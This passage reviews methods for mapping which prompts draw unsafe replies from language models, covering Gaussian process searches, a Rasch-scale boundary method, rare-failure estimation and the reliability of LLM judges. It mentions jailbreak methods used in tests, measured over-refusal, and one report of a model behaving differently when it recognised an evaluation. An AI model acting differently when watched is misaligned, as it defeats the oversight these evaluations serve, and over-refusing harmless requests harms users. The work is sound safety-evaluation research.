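The structure also differs between models. For Qwen, 35 simple text statistics, such as length, punctuation and keywords, predicted hidden failures about as well as the embedding did (2.48 times the random rate, against 2.44). For Gemma, the same statistics did little better than random, at 1.12 times the rate, while the embedding reached 1.73. A kernel that suits one model may therefore need refitting for another.

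Part of the problem is that a prompt's embedding reflects its topic, which isn't always what makes a model fail. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures, addresses this by having GPT-5.2 describe each error and embedding that description together with the question. Questions that produce the same kind of mistake then lie close together. This works for sorting failures after the fact, but it can't place an untested prompt.

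Huang and colleagues also tried adding the target's written reasoning to the embedding. Joining the texts before embedding them cut the DICES error from 0.178 to 0.084, but raised the error on a set of law questions from 0.080 to 0.272. Embedding the two texts separately and averaging the results did better on the law questions (0.104) but left the DICES error at 0.177. For a harm map, the target would first have to reply to every prompt, which takes computing time but no ratings, so the method may be worth trying where human raters are the main expense.

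### When other models mislead

A prior learned from the wrong models can be worse than no prior, a problem called negative transfer. In one test on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues built each prior from just two earlier models, and the worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as the best pairs.

ProEval addresses this by learning only from models that behave like the target. It clusters the models by their question-by-question scores on other benchmarks and uses only those in the target's cluster. If fewer than three remain, it abstains. It abstained in 17 of 78 combinations of model and benchmark. Its mean error in the other 61 was 0.027, compared with 0.039 when the same method had to answer in all 78.

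Much of that gain comes from dropping hard cases. Using all the other models, with no clustering and no abstentions, gave a mean error of 0.028. Clustering with abstention had a slightly lower median error, 0.011 against 0.013. A stricter rule also uses all the other models but abstains unless at least one has scores that correlate strongly with the target's. It reduced the mean error to 0.017 but gave no answer in 42 of the 78 cases.

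Some of the published estimates also have large errors. For Gemma 3 12B, a small model that fell outside the main cluster in some comparisons, the estimate based on other models' scores differed from the true GSM8K error rate by 0.298, compared with 0.063 for random sampling.

This problem would be harder for a developer mapping unsafe prompts. Two models can make the same mistakes in mathematics despite having had different safety training, so the clusters would have to come from earlier safety ratings. Even then, a new model might match its cluster everywhere except in the one area where its training went wrong. Abstaining is also less useful for a map than for an average, because the prior may be reliable for some prompts and not others, but ProEval decides only once, for the whole benchmark, whether to abstain.

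### Yes-or-no labels

ProEval's scores are all 0 or 1, but its GP treats them as measurements with Gaussian noise. Huang and colleagues chose this because it keeps the formulas exact and fast to compute. The standard alternative, GP classification, places the GP on a hidden function g(x), which can take any value, and converts it to a probability with f(x) = Φ(g(x)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Predictions then always lie between 0 and 1, and the noise has the right size at every probability. However, the updated distribution no longer has an exact formula, so one has to approximate it.

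When Huang and colleagues tried a GP classifier at a 1% budget, its estimate of the average on StrategyQA was off by 0.165, compared with 0.062 for random sampling. On SVAMP, a mathematics benchmark, the errors were 0.052 and 0.065, respectively. They say that firm conclusions would need more work. These tests also concern averages, in which errors on individual prompts can cancel out, as they can't in a map of unsafe prompts.

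Research on human perception has used level set estimation with yes-or-no results. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) wanted to find the stimuli that people detect at least 75% of the time. They showed that, given a normal approximation for g, one can calculate exactly how a yes or a no at one point would change the probability that any other point lies above the threshold. This makes it practical to choose the measurement expected to most reduce uncertainty about which points in the whole domain lie above the threshold.

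Suppose that h = 0.5 and that g has mean 0 and variance 1 at every prompt, so each prompt has an even chance of being unsafe. One harmful reply to prompt A raises A's chance to 75%, and raises the chance to 69% for a paraphrase whose value of g has a correlation of 0.8 with A's. A harmless reply instead lowers these chances to 25% and 31%. Learning for certain whether a prompt is unsafe would give one bit of information. A single test of A gives 0.19 bits about A and 0.11 bits about each such paraphrase. If A has ten of them, the test gives about 1.3 bits in total, nearly seven times as much as testing an isolated prompt, but straddle would score the two prompts equally.

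Letham and colleagues found that this difference matters more as the number of dimensions grows. Straddle was among the best rules with two variables. With six, it did no better than spreading the measurements evenly without looking at the results, and with eight it did clearly worse. Rules based on the whole domain did best, especially one that maximises information about every point's label. Rules based only on the measured point tended to get stuck at the edges of the domain, where uncertainty is large and a single yes-or-no result hardly reduces it. In the six-variable test, one such rule placed 99% of its measurements near an edge.

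A pool of prompts has no edges in this sense, but some prompts are unlike the rest, such as garbled text or requests in rare languages. Their variance is high and testing them gives little information about other prompts, so a rule like straddle could waste much of its budget on them. ProEval's rule has the same weakness within its failure set because it also uses the variance of one prompt at a time. TruVaR should avoid this problem because it counts a test's effect on all undecided prompts, though its formula assumes Gaussian noise. Letham and colleagues recommend always including random or evenly spread measurements as a baseline, and tests of these methods on prompts should do the same.

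### No combined system yet

Huang and colleagues leave differences in rater cost to future work. Their GP has one noise variance for all scores and no term for a rater's bias, so it can't be used to choose between a judge and a human. As of early December 2026, no published system appears to combine GP-based level set estimation with both an LLM judge and human raters.

The study by Broadwater and Broadwater comes closest in its data. GPT-4o-mini judged all the replies from their two models, and one author rated 200 of the AIRBench replies, agreeing with the judge on 80.0% of them. The study used these human ratings only to validate the judge, not to correct its labels or choose which prompts got more replies. The ranking came from a classifier built on decision trees instead of a GP. Broadwater and Broadwater suggest "reliability maps" as a future application, but say these would need testing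 on real traffic first.

An uncorrected judge is more dangerous when it is used to search for failures. Suppose that 1% of a pool is unsafe and the judge consistently flags 2% of the safe prompts as well. About two thirds of the flagged prompts are then false alarms, and a search for high scores will target them. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. They estimate a model's average loss by using a smaller language model to pick examples on which the target is likely to do badly, which typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random choice. The method did poorly for one version of Llama 2 70B on a film review dataset, and they traced this to the dataset's many wrong labels.

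Existing statistical methods can combine different kinds of rating in one GP. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (Wu, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) fits a single hidden function to several types of data at once, such as yes-or-no answers and ratings on a scale. Each type has its own noise model, and an approximate fitting method adds up their contributions. In simulated searches for stimuli that people can't reliably detect, supplementing yes-or-no answers with the function's known values at a few points gave more accurate maps than adding invented yes-or-no answers at the same points. A developer could likewise fix the function's value near zero for obviously harmless prompts without paying for any ratings.

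With this method, a judge's five-point scores and a human's yes-or-no verdicts could inform the same map. But Wu and colleagues assume that all the data come from one function and that the errors are independent once its values are known. A biased judge violates this, so the method shares TruVaR's weakness. In their experiments, the GP also adapted slowly to new answers when they gave the supplied values almost complete weight, which is a mild warning against relying too heavily on one source.

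ProEval's learned prior offers another way to use a judge. The judge's ratings of earlier models could set the prior mean and kernel, and human ratings of the new model could be the measurements. People could then correct the judge wherever they rated a reply. With the score-based kernel, however, they couldn't correct it on prompts the judge had always rated harmless, because the GP would assign those prompts zero variance.

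Engineers who search for conditions where a design fails already choose the location and source of each measurement jointly. In the methods that Chaudhuri and Willcox review, the GP also models how the sources are related, so a fast but less accurate simulation is worth running only if its result reduces uncertainty about the accurate simulation. Some of these methods give each source its own function and learn the correlation between the functions. For prompts, one function would represent the judge's average score and another the human raters' average score, and the map would use the human raters' function.

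## Dynamic Boundary Evaluation: finding prompts a model fails half the time

An evaluator can look for the edge of an unsafe region without a Gaussian process. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, the method in Wang, Yu and Zhang's *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), searches for prompts that a model passes about half the time. It puts prompts and models on a single scale and doesn't use embeddings. The paper reports tests on four kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that look dangerous. For a harmful request, a pass is a safe reply, so f is 1 minus the pass probability, and a prompt with a pass probability of 0.5 lies on the boundary for h = 0.5.

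### The Rasch model

The scale comes from a formula that Georg Rasch published in 1960 for intelligence and school tests. The probability that a model passes a prompt is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the prompt's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model passes half the time. If its ability is 2.2 higher, it passes 90% of the time, and if it is 4.6 higher, 99%. Only the difference matters, so Wang and colleagues set the average ability of their reference models to zero.

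The formula also explains why Dynamic Boundary Evaluation looks for prompts with a pass probability near 0.5. The information one reply gives about θ is p(1 − p), where p is the pass probability. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so measuring a model's ability equally precisely with prompts it passes 99% of the time takes about 25 times as many replies.

Once θ and β are known, the formula labels a prompt for any threshold. The model fails it more often than h if

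β > θ − log((1 − h)/h)

At h = 0.5 this is simply β > θ. At h = 0.01, it also includes prompts up to 4.6 units easier.

### Building the scale

To measure difficulty, Wang and colleagues used nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families. For each behaviour, they generated 500 prompts by applying up to three ready-made alterations to plain requests to make them harder to handle correctly. They planned to collect 40 replies from each model to each prompt, or 180,000 per behaviour. A language model judged the replies to harmful requests and to over-refusal prompts.

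They kept a prompt only if at least one panel model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 293 prompts for harmful requests and 299 for over-refusal. To save replies, they first collected 14 per model on each prompt and dropped any prompt on which every model passed all 14 or failed all 14. They estimate that this saves 11% to 12% of replies on the two behaviours.

The ranking of prompts by difficulty hardly depends on which models are in the panel. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation removed one model at a time and refitted the scale, and the rank correlation with the original difficulties never fell below 0.978 on any behaviour. But the typical shift in difficulty was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance would produce if the Rasch model were correct, and in each category at least one prompt moved by more than 10 units. Such errors largely cancel when one estimates a model's ability from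 hundreds of prompts, but on a map each one can give a prompt the wrong label.

### Searching for prompts at 50%

If the prompts are too easy or too hard for a new model, a search writes better ones. It treats the task as a bandit problem, in which one has to learn which options pay off while choosing among them. In each round it picks a request, the number of alterations and the alterations themselves, and a language model combines them into one prompt. The search then estimates the target's pass rate p from several replies and records the reward

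1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.5 at 25% or 75%, and 0 if the model always passes or always fails. The search picks requests and alterations by drawing a random guess at each option's reward, based on the results so far, and taking the option with the highest guess. Guesses vary widely for options with few trials, so the search still chooses those options sometimes. It shifts towards more alterations when a prompt is too easy and fewer when it is too hard.

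Straddle uses the GP's prediction and uncertainty to score untested prompts. The bandit search doesn't predict results for individual prompts and learns only which ingredients tend to produce boundary prompts, but it needs neither a kernel nor access to the model's weights.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on each of the nine panel models, then had all nine answer the prompts it found and used the results to estimate the prompts' difficulty. For over-refusal, the Rasch model's average predicted pass rate on a model's own boundary prompts was between 0.48 and 0.61 for all nine models. For harmful requests, it was between 0.47 and 0.63 for seven of them. The search also found harder prompts for stronger models, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.90. These figures don't measure how many queries the search saved.

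The two exceptions on harmful requests were Mistral-Nemo, at 0.71, and a small DeepSeek distillation, at 0.83. The search selected these prompts because the target passed them about half the time, yet the fitted difficulties imply that a model of its ability should pass most of them. The search probably found weaknesses that the other models don't share.

### Refusing too little and too much

Wang and colleagues then placed five models from other families on the scale. The table gives each model's ability, based on all the retained prompts. The percentages come from applying the Rasch formula to a prompt of difficulty 0, which a model of average panel ability passes half the time.

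| Model | Harmful requests: ability | Pass rate | Over-refusal: ability | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel range | −0.76 to 1.05 | 32–74% | −1.27 to 0.81 | 22–69% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.02 | 73% | 0.46 | 61% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.30 | 57% | −0.54 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | 2.19 | 90% | −0.25 | 44% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.78 | 86% | −1.18 | 24% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 3.60 | 97% | −2.20 | 10% |

Falcon is the best of the five at refusing harmful requests and the worst at answering harmless ones. A map of unsafe prompts alone would make it look excellent, so a developer would want a second map for over-refusal. But the trade-off isn't strict, since Mistral-Nemo was the worst at refusing harmful requests and the second worst at answering harmless ones.

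Three of the five models were above the panel's range on harmful requests. The quick version of the test, which picks each prompt using the current estimate of θ, works poorly for such models because few prompts are hard enough. It estimated Falcon's θ at 4.91, whereas all 293 prompts gave 3.60. Adding 47 new boundary prompts from the search brought the two estimates closer together, to 3.12 and 3.28 respectively.

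### One scale or many regions

If the difficulty of each prompt is known, the Rasch model describes a model's whole map with one number. This makes models easy to compare, but it forces their unsafe regions to be nested. If model A has a higher ability than model B, every prompt that is unsafe for A must also be unsafe for B. If a prompt is unsafe for only one model in a group, that model must be the weakest. The results for Mistral-Nemo and the DeepSeek distillation suggest that real models don't fit this pattern. A GP map of each model could show its individual weaknesses because it doesn't assume that the same prompts are hard for every model.

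In the Rasch model, a failure on any prompt lowers the estimate of θ and so raises the predicted failure rate on every other prompt. With ProEval's score-based prior, a failure can also lower the predicted failure rate on some prompts.

A GP can predict f for any prompt with an embedding, even if no model has answered it, provided similar prompts get similar scores. The Rasch model doesn't use the text, so it can't estimate a new prompt's difficulty until the panel has answered it. At 40 replies per model, that takes 360 replies per prompt, or about two million for a pool of 5,694 prompts. After that, a developer can estimate a new model's θ from its replies to a small part of the pool and predict its results on the rest. Any bias in the judge would bias the difficulty estimates, and through them the estimates for every later model.

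One could combine the approaches by using the Rasch prediction as the GP's prior mean. The GP would then need to learn only where the new model differs from the prediction based on its overall ability. No published system appears to do this.

### What five clean replies show

A prompt that draws harmful replies half the time is easy to recognise as unsafe after a few tries. For a model with millions of users, a failure rate of 1% or less may also be unacceptable, but Dynamic Boundary Evaluation is poorly suited to finding prompts that fail so rarely. If all nine panel models fail a prompt 1% of the time, the 20–80% rule removes it from the scale.

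If a prompt fails at rate f, the chance of no failure in N independent replies is (1 − f)ᴺ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failure in five replies is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Even at a failure rate of 20%, it is about 33%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard exact interval to this problem. If all N replies are clean, the upper end of the 95% interval for f is 1 − 0.025^(1/N).

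| Clean replies | Chance of this result if f = 1% | Upper limit on f |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 52% |
| 40 | 67% | 8.8% |
| 150 | 22% | 2.4% |
| 368 | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Showing that every prompt in a pool of 5,694 fails at most about 1% of the time would therefore take about 2.1 million replies, if all of them were clean and each prompt had to be tested separately. The failure rate also depends on the temperature. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful replies to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. More replies also can't correct for a model behaving differently when it treats the situation as a test. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic reported signs in 43% of its automated audit transcripts that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had done so and that this had affected a choice.

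When all five replies to a prompt are safe, estimating the noise variance from those replies gives zero, so the GP wrongly treats f = 0 as an exact measurement. If the true rate of unsafe replies is 1%, the average of five replies has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points.

### Choosing which clean prompts to test again

Testing every prompt hundreds of times is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts with no failures in five replies would fail later. There were 4,923 such prompts for Qwen and 5,610 for Gemma. In the separate run of 150 replies per prompt, 790 of the Qwen prompts (16.0%) and 214 of the Gemma prompts (3.8%) failed at least once.

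They trained a tree-based classifier on the five-reply results, with the embedding and simple text statistics as inputs, and ranked the clean prompts by predicted risk. In the top tenth, 201 of 493 prompts (40.8%) later failed on Qwen and 40 of 561 (7.1%) on Gemma. The table compares this ranking with simpler ones by the number of hidden failures in the top tenth, relative to random choice.

| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
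|---|---|---|
| Longest prompt first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Average similarity to the five closest known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of known failures among the 20 nearest neighbours | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Decision trees, embedding and text | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Decision trees, all features | 2.50 | 2.06 |

The 95% interval for the main classifier is 2.30 to 2.81 on Qwen and 1.34 to 2.36 on Gemma. Both neighbour methods score within these intervals, as does sorting by length on Gemma, so there is little evidence that the classifier beats them. Broadwater and Broadwater also tried the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, but hidden failures were too rare there to support a firm conclusion. Without a safety instruction, the top tenth of the ranking contained three of the 21 hidden failures.

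The ranking reduces the number of follow-up replies needed to find a hidden failure from about 930 to about 370 for Qwen, and from about 3,900 to 2,100 for Gemma. Stopping at a prompt's first failure would reduce both figures further. The ranking still only identifies prompts worth testing, because the classifier's scores aren't calibrated estimates of f and can't show whether a prompt's f is above or below a threshold.

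Deep sampling also gives a judge more chances to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random, 78% of safe prompts will get at least one flag in 150 replies. This can't have happened on Gemma, where only 290 of the 5,694 prompts got any flag in 150 replies. False alarms spread evenly over all replies must have been rarer than about one in 2,900. Any false alarms beyond that rate were concentrated on particular prompts, which makes them bias.

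### Estimating tail risk for one prompt

For a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries, Angell and colleagues avoid waiting for failures by sampling from an unsafe version of the model. They create it by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies, then correct for the change by weighting each reply:

estimate of f = (1/k) Σ [P_target(reply) / P_unsafe(reply)] × harm(reply)

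Here k is the number of replies, the two probabilities are the ones the original and unsafe models assign to the reply, and harm(reply) is 1 if the judge flags the reply and 0 otherwise.

Suppose f is 0.0001 and every harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe model. About 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe model will be harmful. Weighting each one by 1/2,000 gives the right estimate, with a standard error of about 9% of f. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million replies for the same accuracy. The gain is far smaller in practice because the weights vary greatly between replies. Angell and colleagues report matching the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

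Their comparison used 10,000 ordinary replies per request and excluded requests for which none of these were harmful, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, such as the one-in-a-million rate for Phi-4. Checking those directly takes a very large number of samples. For one story prompt, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives a reference rate of 0.0000124 for toxic continuations, based on 1,048,576 samples. Only about 13 of those were toxic, so even the reference rate has a standard error of about 28% of its value.

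One could instead train a model to recognise replies that are heading towards harm and use it to steer the sampling. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling gives only one training example per 1/f replies. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics, but according to Angell and colleagues, its experiments concern the readability of a small model's stories, not harm.

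Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, rather than an estimate. The bound is certain to hold, given the judge's labels. A reply is a path through a tree of possible next words, and the model assigns a probability to every branch. Their algorithm explores branches that seem likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of those that the judge flags. Unexplored branches can only add to the total. If the bound exceeds h, the prompt is unsafe, even if the algorithm chose its branches badly. A low bound doesn't show that a prompt is safe, so labeling a prompt safe on the map would still require many clean replies. The proof also assumes that a harmful reply stays harmful whatever the model writes next, which may be wrong if the model retracts or corrects it.

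Both methods need access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator can't use them on a closed model. Angell and colleagues' estimates can also help forecast failures on untested prompts. If a fraction F of sampled prompts have a failure rate below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure rate at or above that level is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 63%. Using 30% of the StrongREJECT rewordings, Angell and colleagues predicted this chance well for the other 70%. That was an easy test because the random split put rewordings of the same request on both sides. The forecast also doesn't identify which prompts are dangerous.

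Weighted sampling is especially sensitive to a judge's mistakes. The unsafe model refuses less often than the original, so a refusal can have a weight well above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal with a weight of 5 among 500 replies, the estimate rises by 0.01, which is 100 times the true rate in the example above.

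## How LLM judges err when checked against human raters

Studies that compare LLM judges with human raters report agreement on harm ranging from little better than guessing to well over 90%. Much of this variation comes from which replies the researchers checked. Plain refusals are easy to classify, so a sample full of them produces high agreement. A map of unsafe prompts depends more on borderline replies, and judges can do much worse on those.

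### Sorting real harm from false alarms

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, reports some of the lowest figures. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They submitted the requests either as written or through one of four automated methods for getting past safety training. People then rated 6,642 replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired workers to label the rest. They reviewed 90 assignments and found 95% agreement on whether the reply was harmful.

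Human raters saw only replies that the StrongREJECT classifier had scored above 0.5. They labelled 1,437 of these (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, although the paper swaps the two percentages. So 78% of the classifier's flags were false alarms. If each flag were independently right 22% of the time, a prompt would need 13 flagged replies for a 95% chance that at least one was harmful. With a judge like this, it would be a mistake to stop at a prompt's first flagged reply, even though doing so saves ratings.

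The researchers then tested four other judges: AegisGuard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the labelled replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges averaged 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy changed with each of three shifts:

- **The kind of adversarial prompt.** For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the method.
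- **The model being judged.** When the requests were submitted as written, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.
- **The category of harm.** Accuracy varied between categories and between single requests. On the 41 easiest requests it averaged 70%, which is probably optimistic because the researchers picked those requests by their accuracy on the same data.

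The JailJudge result is the most worrying for a map, because no threshold helps if harmful replies hardly score higher than harmless ones. Moving the threshold can help when a judge is merely too strict or too lenient. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of multimodal assistants, human raters found that 66.2% of replies showed an understanding of the safety problem. The judge's figure was 56.9% with one threshold and 62.7% with a lower one.

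These accuracies don't apply to ordinary traffic. The sample leaves out every reply that StrongREJECT didn't flag, including most plain refusals, so it tests how well a second judge can sort the replies StrongREJECT did flag. It also can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. Errors in the human labels probably explain only a little of the result. If raters mislabeled 5% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones, nearly a fifth of the "harmful" labels would be wrong, because harmless replies were much more common. A perfect judge would still score about 90% on the balanced set.

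### Lenient and strict judges

Other studies find that some judges flag harmless replies and others miss harmful ones. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested two kinds of judge on 596 replies with human labels. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models, prompted to grade the same replies, instead erred by missing harm. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recorded far fewer safety events than human raters did, whichever annotator served as the reference.

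In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable replies, while another judge did the reverse. Fanar missed about twenty violations for every false alarm with one prompt, and about five when the prompt included examples. One judge's built-in safety filter blocked it from rating many replies, especially the bad ones. On a map, the missing ratings would be concentrated in the unsafe region.

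Raw counts of missed harms and false alarms can mislead when the sample contains many more harmful replies than harmless ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked a judge's verdicts on 270 replies and found 26 missed harms and 10 false alarms. The paper's figures imply that about 194 of the replies were harmful and 76 harmless, so the judge was wrong on about 13% of each group, although the paper concludes that the judge is rarely too strict.

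The effect on a map depends on these two rates. Suppose that a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, flags a share a of harmless replies and misses a share m of harmful ones. Its average verdict on prompt x is then

a + (1 − a − m) f(x)

If the judge's miss and false-alarm rates are both 13%, its average verdict is 0.5 when f(x) is 0.5, so the boundary for h = 0.5 doesn't move. For h = 0.1, using the verdicts uncorrected would put every prompt in the unsafe region, because even a prompt that never draws a harmful reply gets an average of 0.13. Raising the threshold on the judge's average to 0.204 would fix this. If a judge misses half of all harm and raises no false alarms, its average never exceeds 0.5, and the corrected threshold for h = 0.5 is 0.25.

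### Where the errors cluster

One corrected threshold works only if a and m are the same across the whole pool. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, give reasons to doubt that. They had six judges rate GPT-4o-mini's replies to two groups of requests, one about regulated advice, such as finance, and automated decisions, and the other about violence and similar harms. They translated each exchange into five languages and checked whether the verdicts changed. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, agreement across languages (Krippendorff's α) was 0.75 on the violence group and 0.29 on the advice group.

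The contrast is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Gemma's verdicts on advice matched 98.75% of the time, and α was low because nearly all of them were the same. GPT-4o-mini had mostly refused the violent requests, which made those replies easier to judge. The study also had no human labels, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Disagreement between judges is a clearer problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other judges rated most of it safe. A map based on Haiku's verdicts would therefore differ from one based on another judge's over a whole region of prompts.

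Judges' errors can also depend on the style of a reply. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that style changes that didn't affect safety raised the share of harmful replies that judges missed by up to 24 percentage points. In tests of four judges on four benchmarks with RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness*, a stress-testing tool, none was consistently reliable when the format, wording or length of a text changed.

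Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe such departures with a formula for the judge's underlying score:

judge's score = β × human score + γ · X

X lists features of the reply, such as its length or sentiment, and γ measures how much each feature shifts the judge's ratings away from human ratings. Six judges showed systematic gaps of this kind on two general benchmarks. Replies to similar prompts often have similar lengths and tones, so the bias would tend to be similar across neighbouring prompts, which CLoVER relies on.

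Finding a judge's errors requires human labels. In tests that didn't involve safety, *Metric Match* reduced the number needed by 32.5%. It has humans label a subset on which the judge agrees with other models about as well as it does on the whole pool. But it estimates only one overall reliability figure, and a judge that is reliable overall can still be wrong about one kind of prompt.

### Asking again

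Repeating a rating helps if the judge's score varies between runs. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each of about 1,750 questions, and counted a question as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three. Averaging eight scores per answer raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, and most of the gain came from the first three scores. The share of ties, which counted as errors, fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. This drop is larger than the gain in accuracy, so repetition may have helped mainly by breaking ties.

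Rerunning a judge helps less when it is judging harm. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave eleven judges 2,303 pairs of replies and asked which reply in each pair was safer. The judges agreed with the majority of three human raters on 62% to 71% of pairs, but a second run changed at most 5.7% of any judge's verdicts. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain however many times the judges were rerun.

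Style errors also persist across repeated readings. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that a reply's tone barely affected the verdicts of most of the eight judges. For the judges it did affect, taking the majority verdict from three readings left nearly all the errors in place. These errors were concentrated in categories where harmful replies are prose rather than code, and a stricter instruction to grade only the content removed most of them. In Lail and Markham's tests, adding one sentence about what to look for also raised single-score accuracy, to 74.7%, at almost no cost.

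### Adding judges

A panel of different judges would remove errors that each makes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far judges share their errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel carries as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges one adds, this can't exceed 1/ρ. The table shows their results on 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

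| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open judges (five models, two prompts each) | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.82 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71.3% |

Although the three frontier models come from different companies, together they provide less information than one and a half independent judges would. Their majority vote was no more accurate than the three models were on average. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent information. With only 300 pairs, gaps of a few points in the last column could be due to chance.

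Some of the shared errors may be errors in the reference labels. If three judges were perfect and 8% of the labels were wrong, each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 1. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation between the ten open judges' errors. But those judges make many errors of their own, so the test provides little evidence about the frontier models.

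LLM judges tend to make the same errors as one another, even when many people have labeled each question. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The nine judges were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human raters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

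The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also tended to make the same mistakes. When exactly one of the other three judges was right, the fourth was right only 34% to 45% of the time. When all three were wrong, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with a panel of three judges chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. The panel agreed with human raters about as well as the best single judge did and was much less sensitive to style, though not immune. Disagreement between judges can therefore help choose prompts for human review, but their agreement isn't enough to label a prompt safe.

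### When judges agree well with people

Several recent studies report much closer agreement between judges and humans. In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o's labels for replies matched the majority of human annotators 92% of the time. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one human on 185 replies and reports a Cohen's κ of 0.86 for harmful compliance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges' severity scores for 80 replies correlated with human scores at 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.78 between humans.

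A shared written standard probably accounts for part of this success. The annotators in *IndicSafeEval* (2026) were native speakers who used the same safety policy and scoring guidelines as the judge. For safe-or-unsafe labels, κ was between 0.81 and 0.84 for three Indian languages, and it was lower for graded scores. By contrast, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's annotators had training and detailed examples that the judges were not given, so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of safety. Their judges also had to compare two replies, which is harder when both are about equally safe.

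Agreement is also easier on clear-cut replies. In *IndicSafe* (2026), κ was 0.64 on a sample of 3,000 replies, and the paper attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases. It bases this on a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses, but that was only slightly higher, at 0.67, so borderline cases may explain less than the paper suggests.

Percentage agreement can also be high when agreement beyond chance is weak. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge of mental health counselling agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of samples, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Most samples were harmful, so a judge that called nearly everything harmful would also have had high percentage agreement. The 80% agreement in Broadwater and Broadwater's study is hard to interpret for the same reason.

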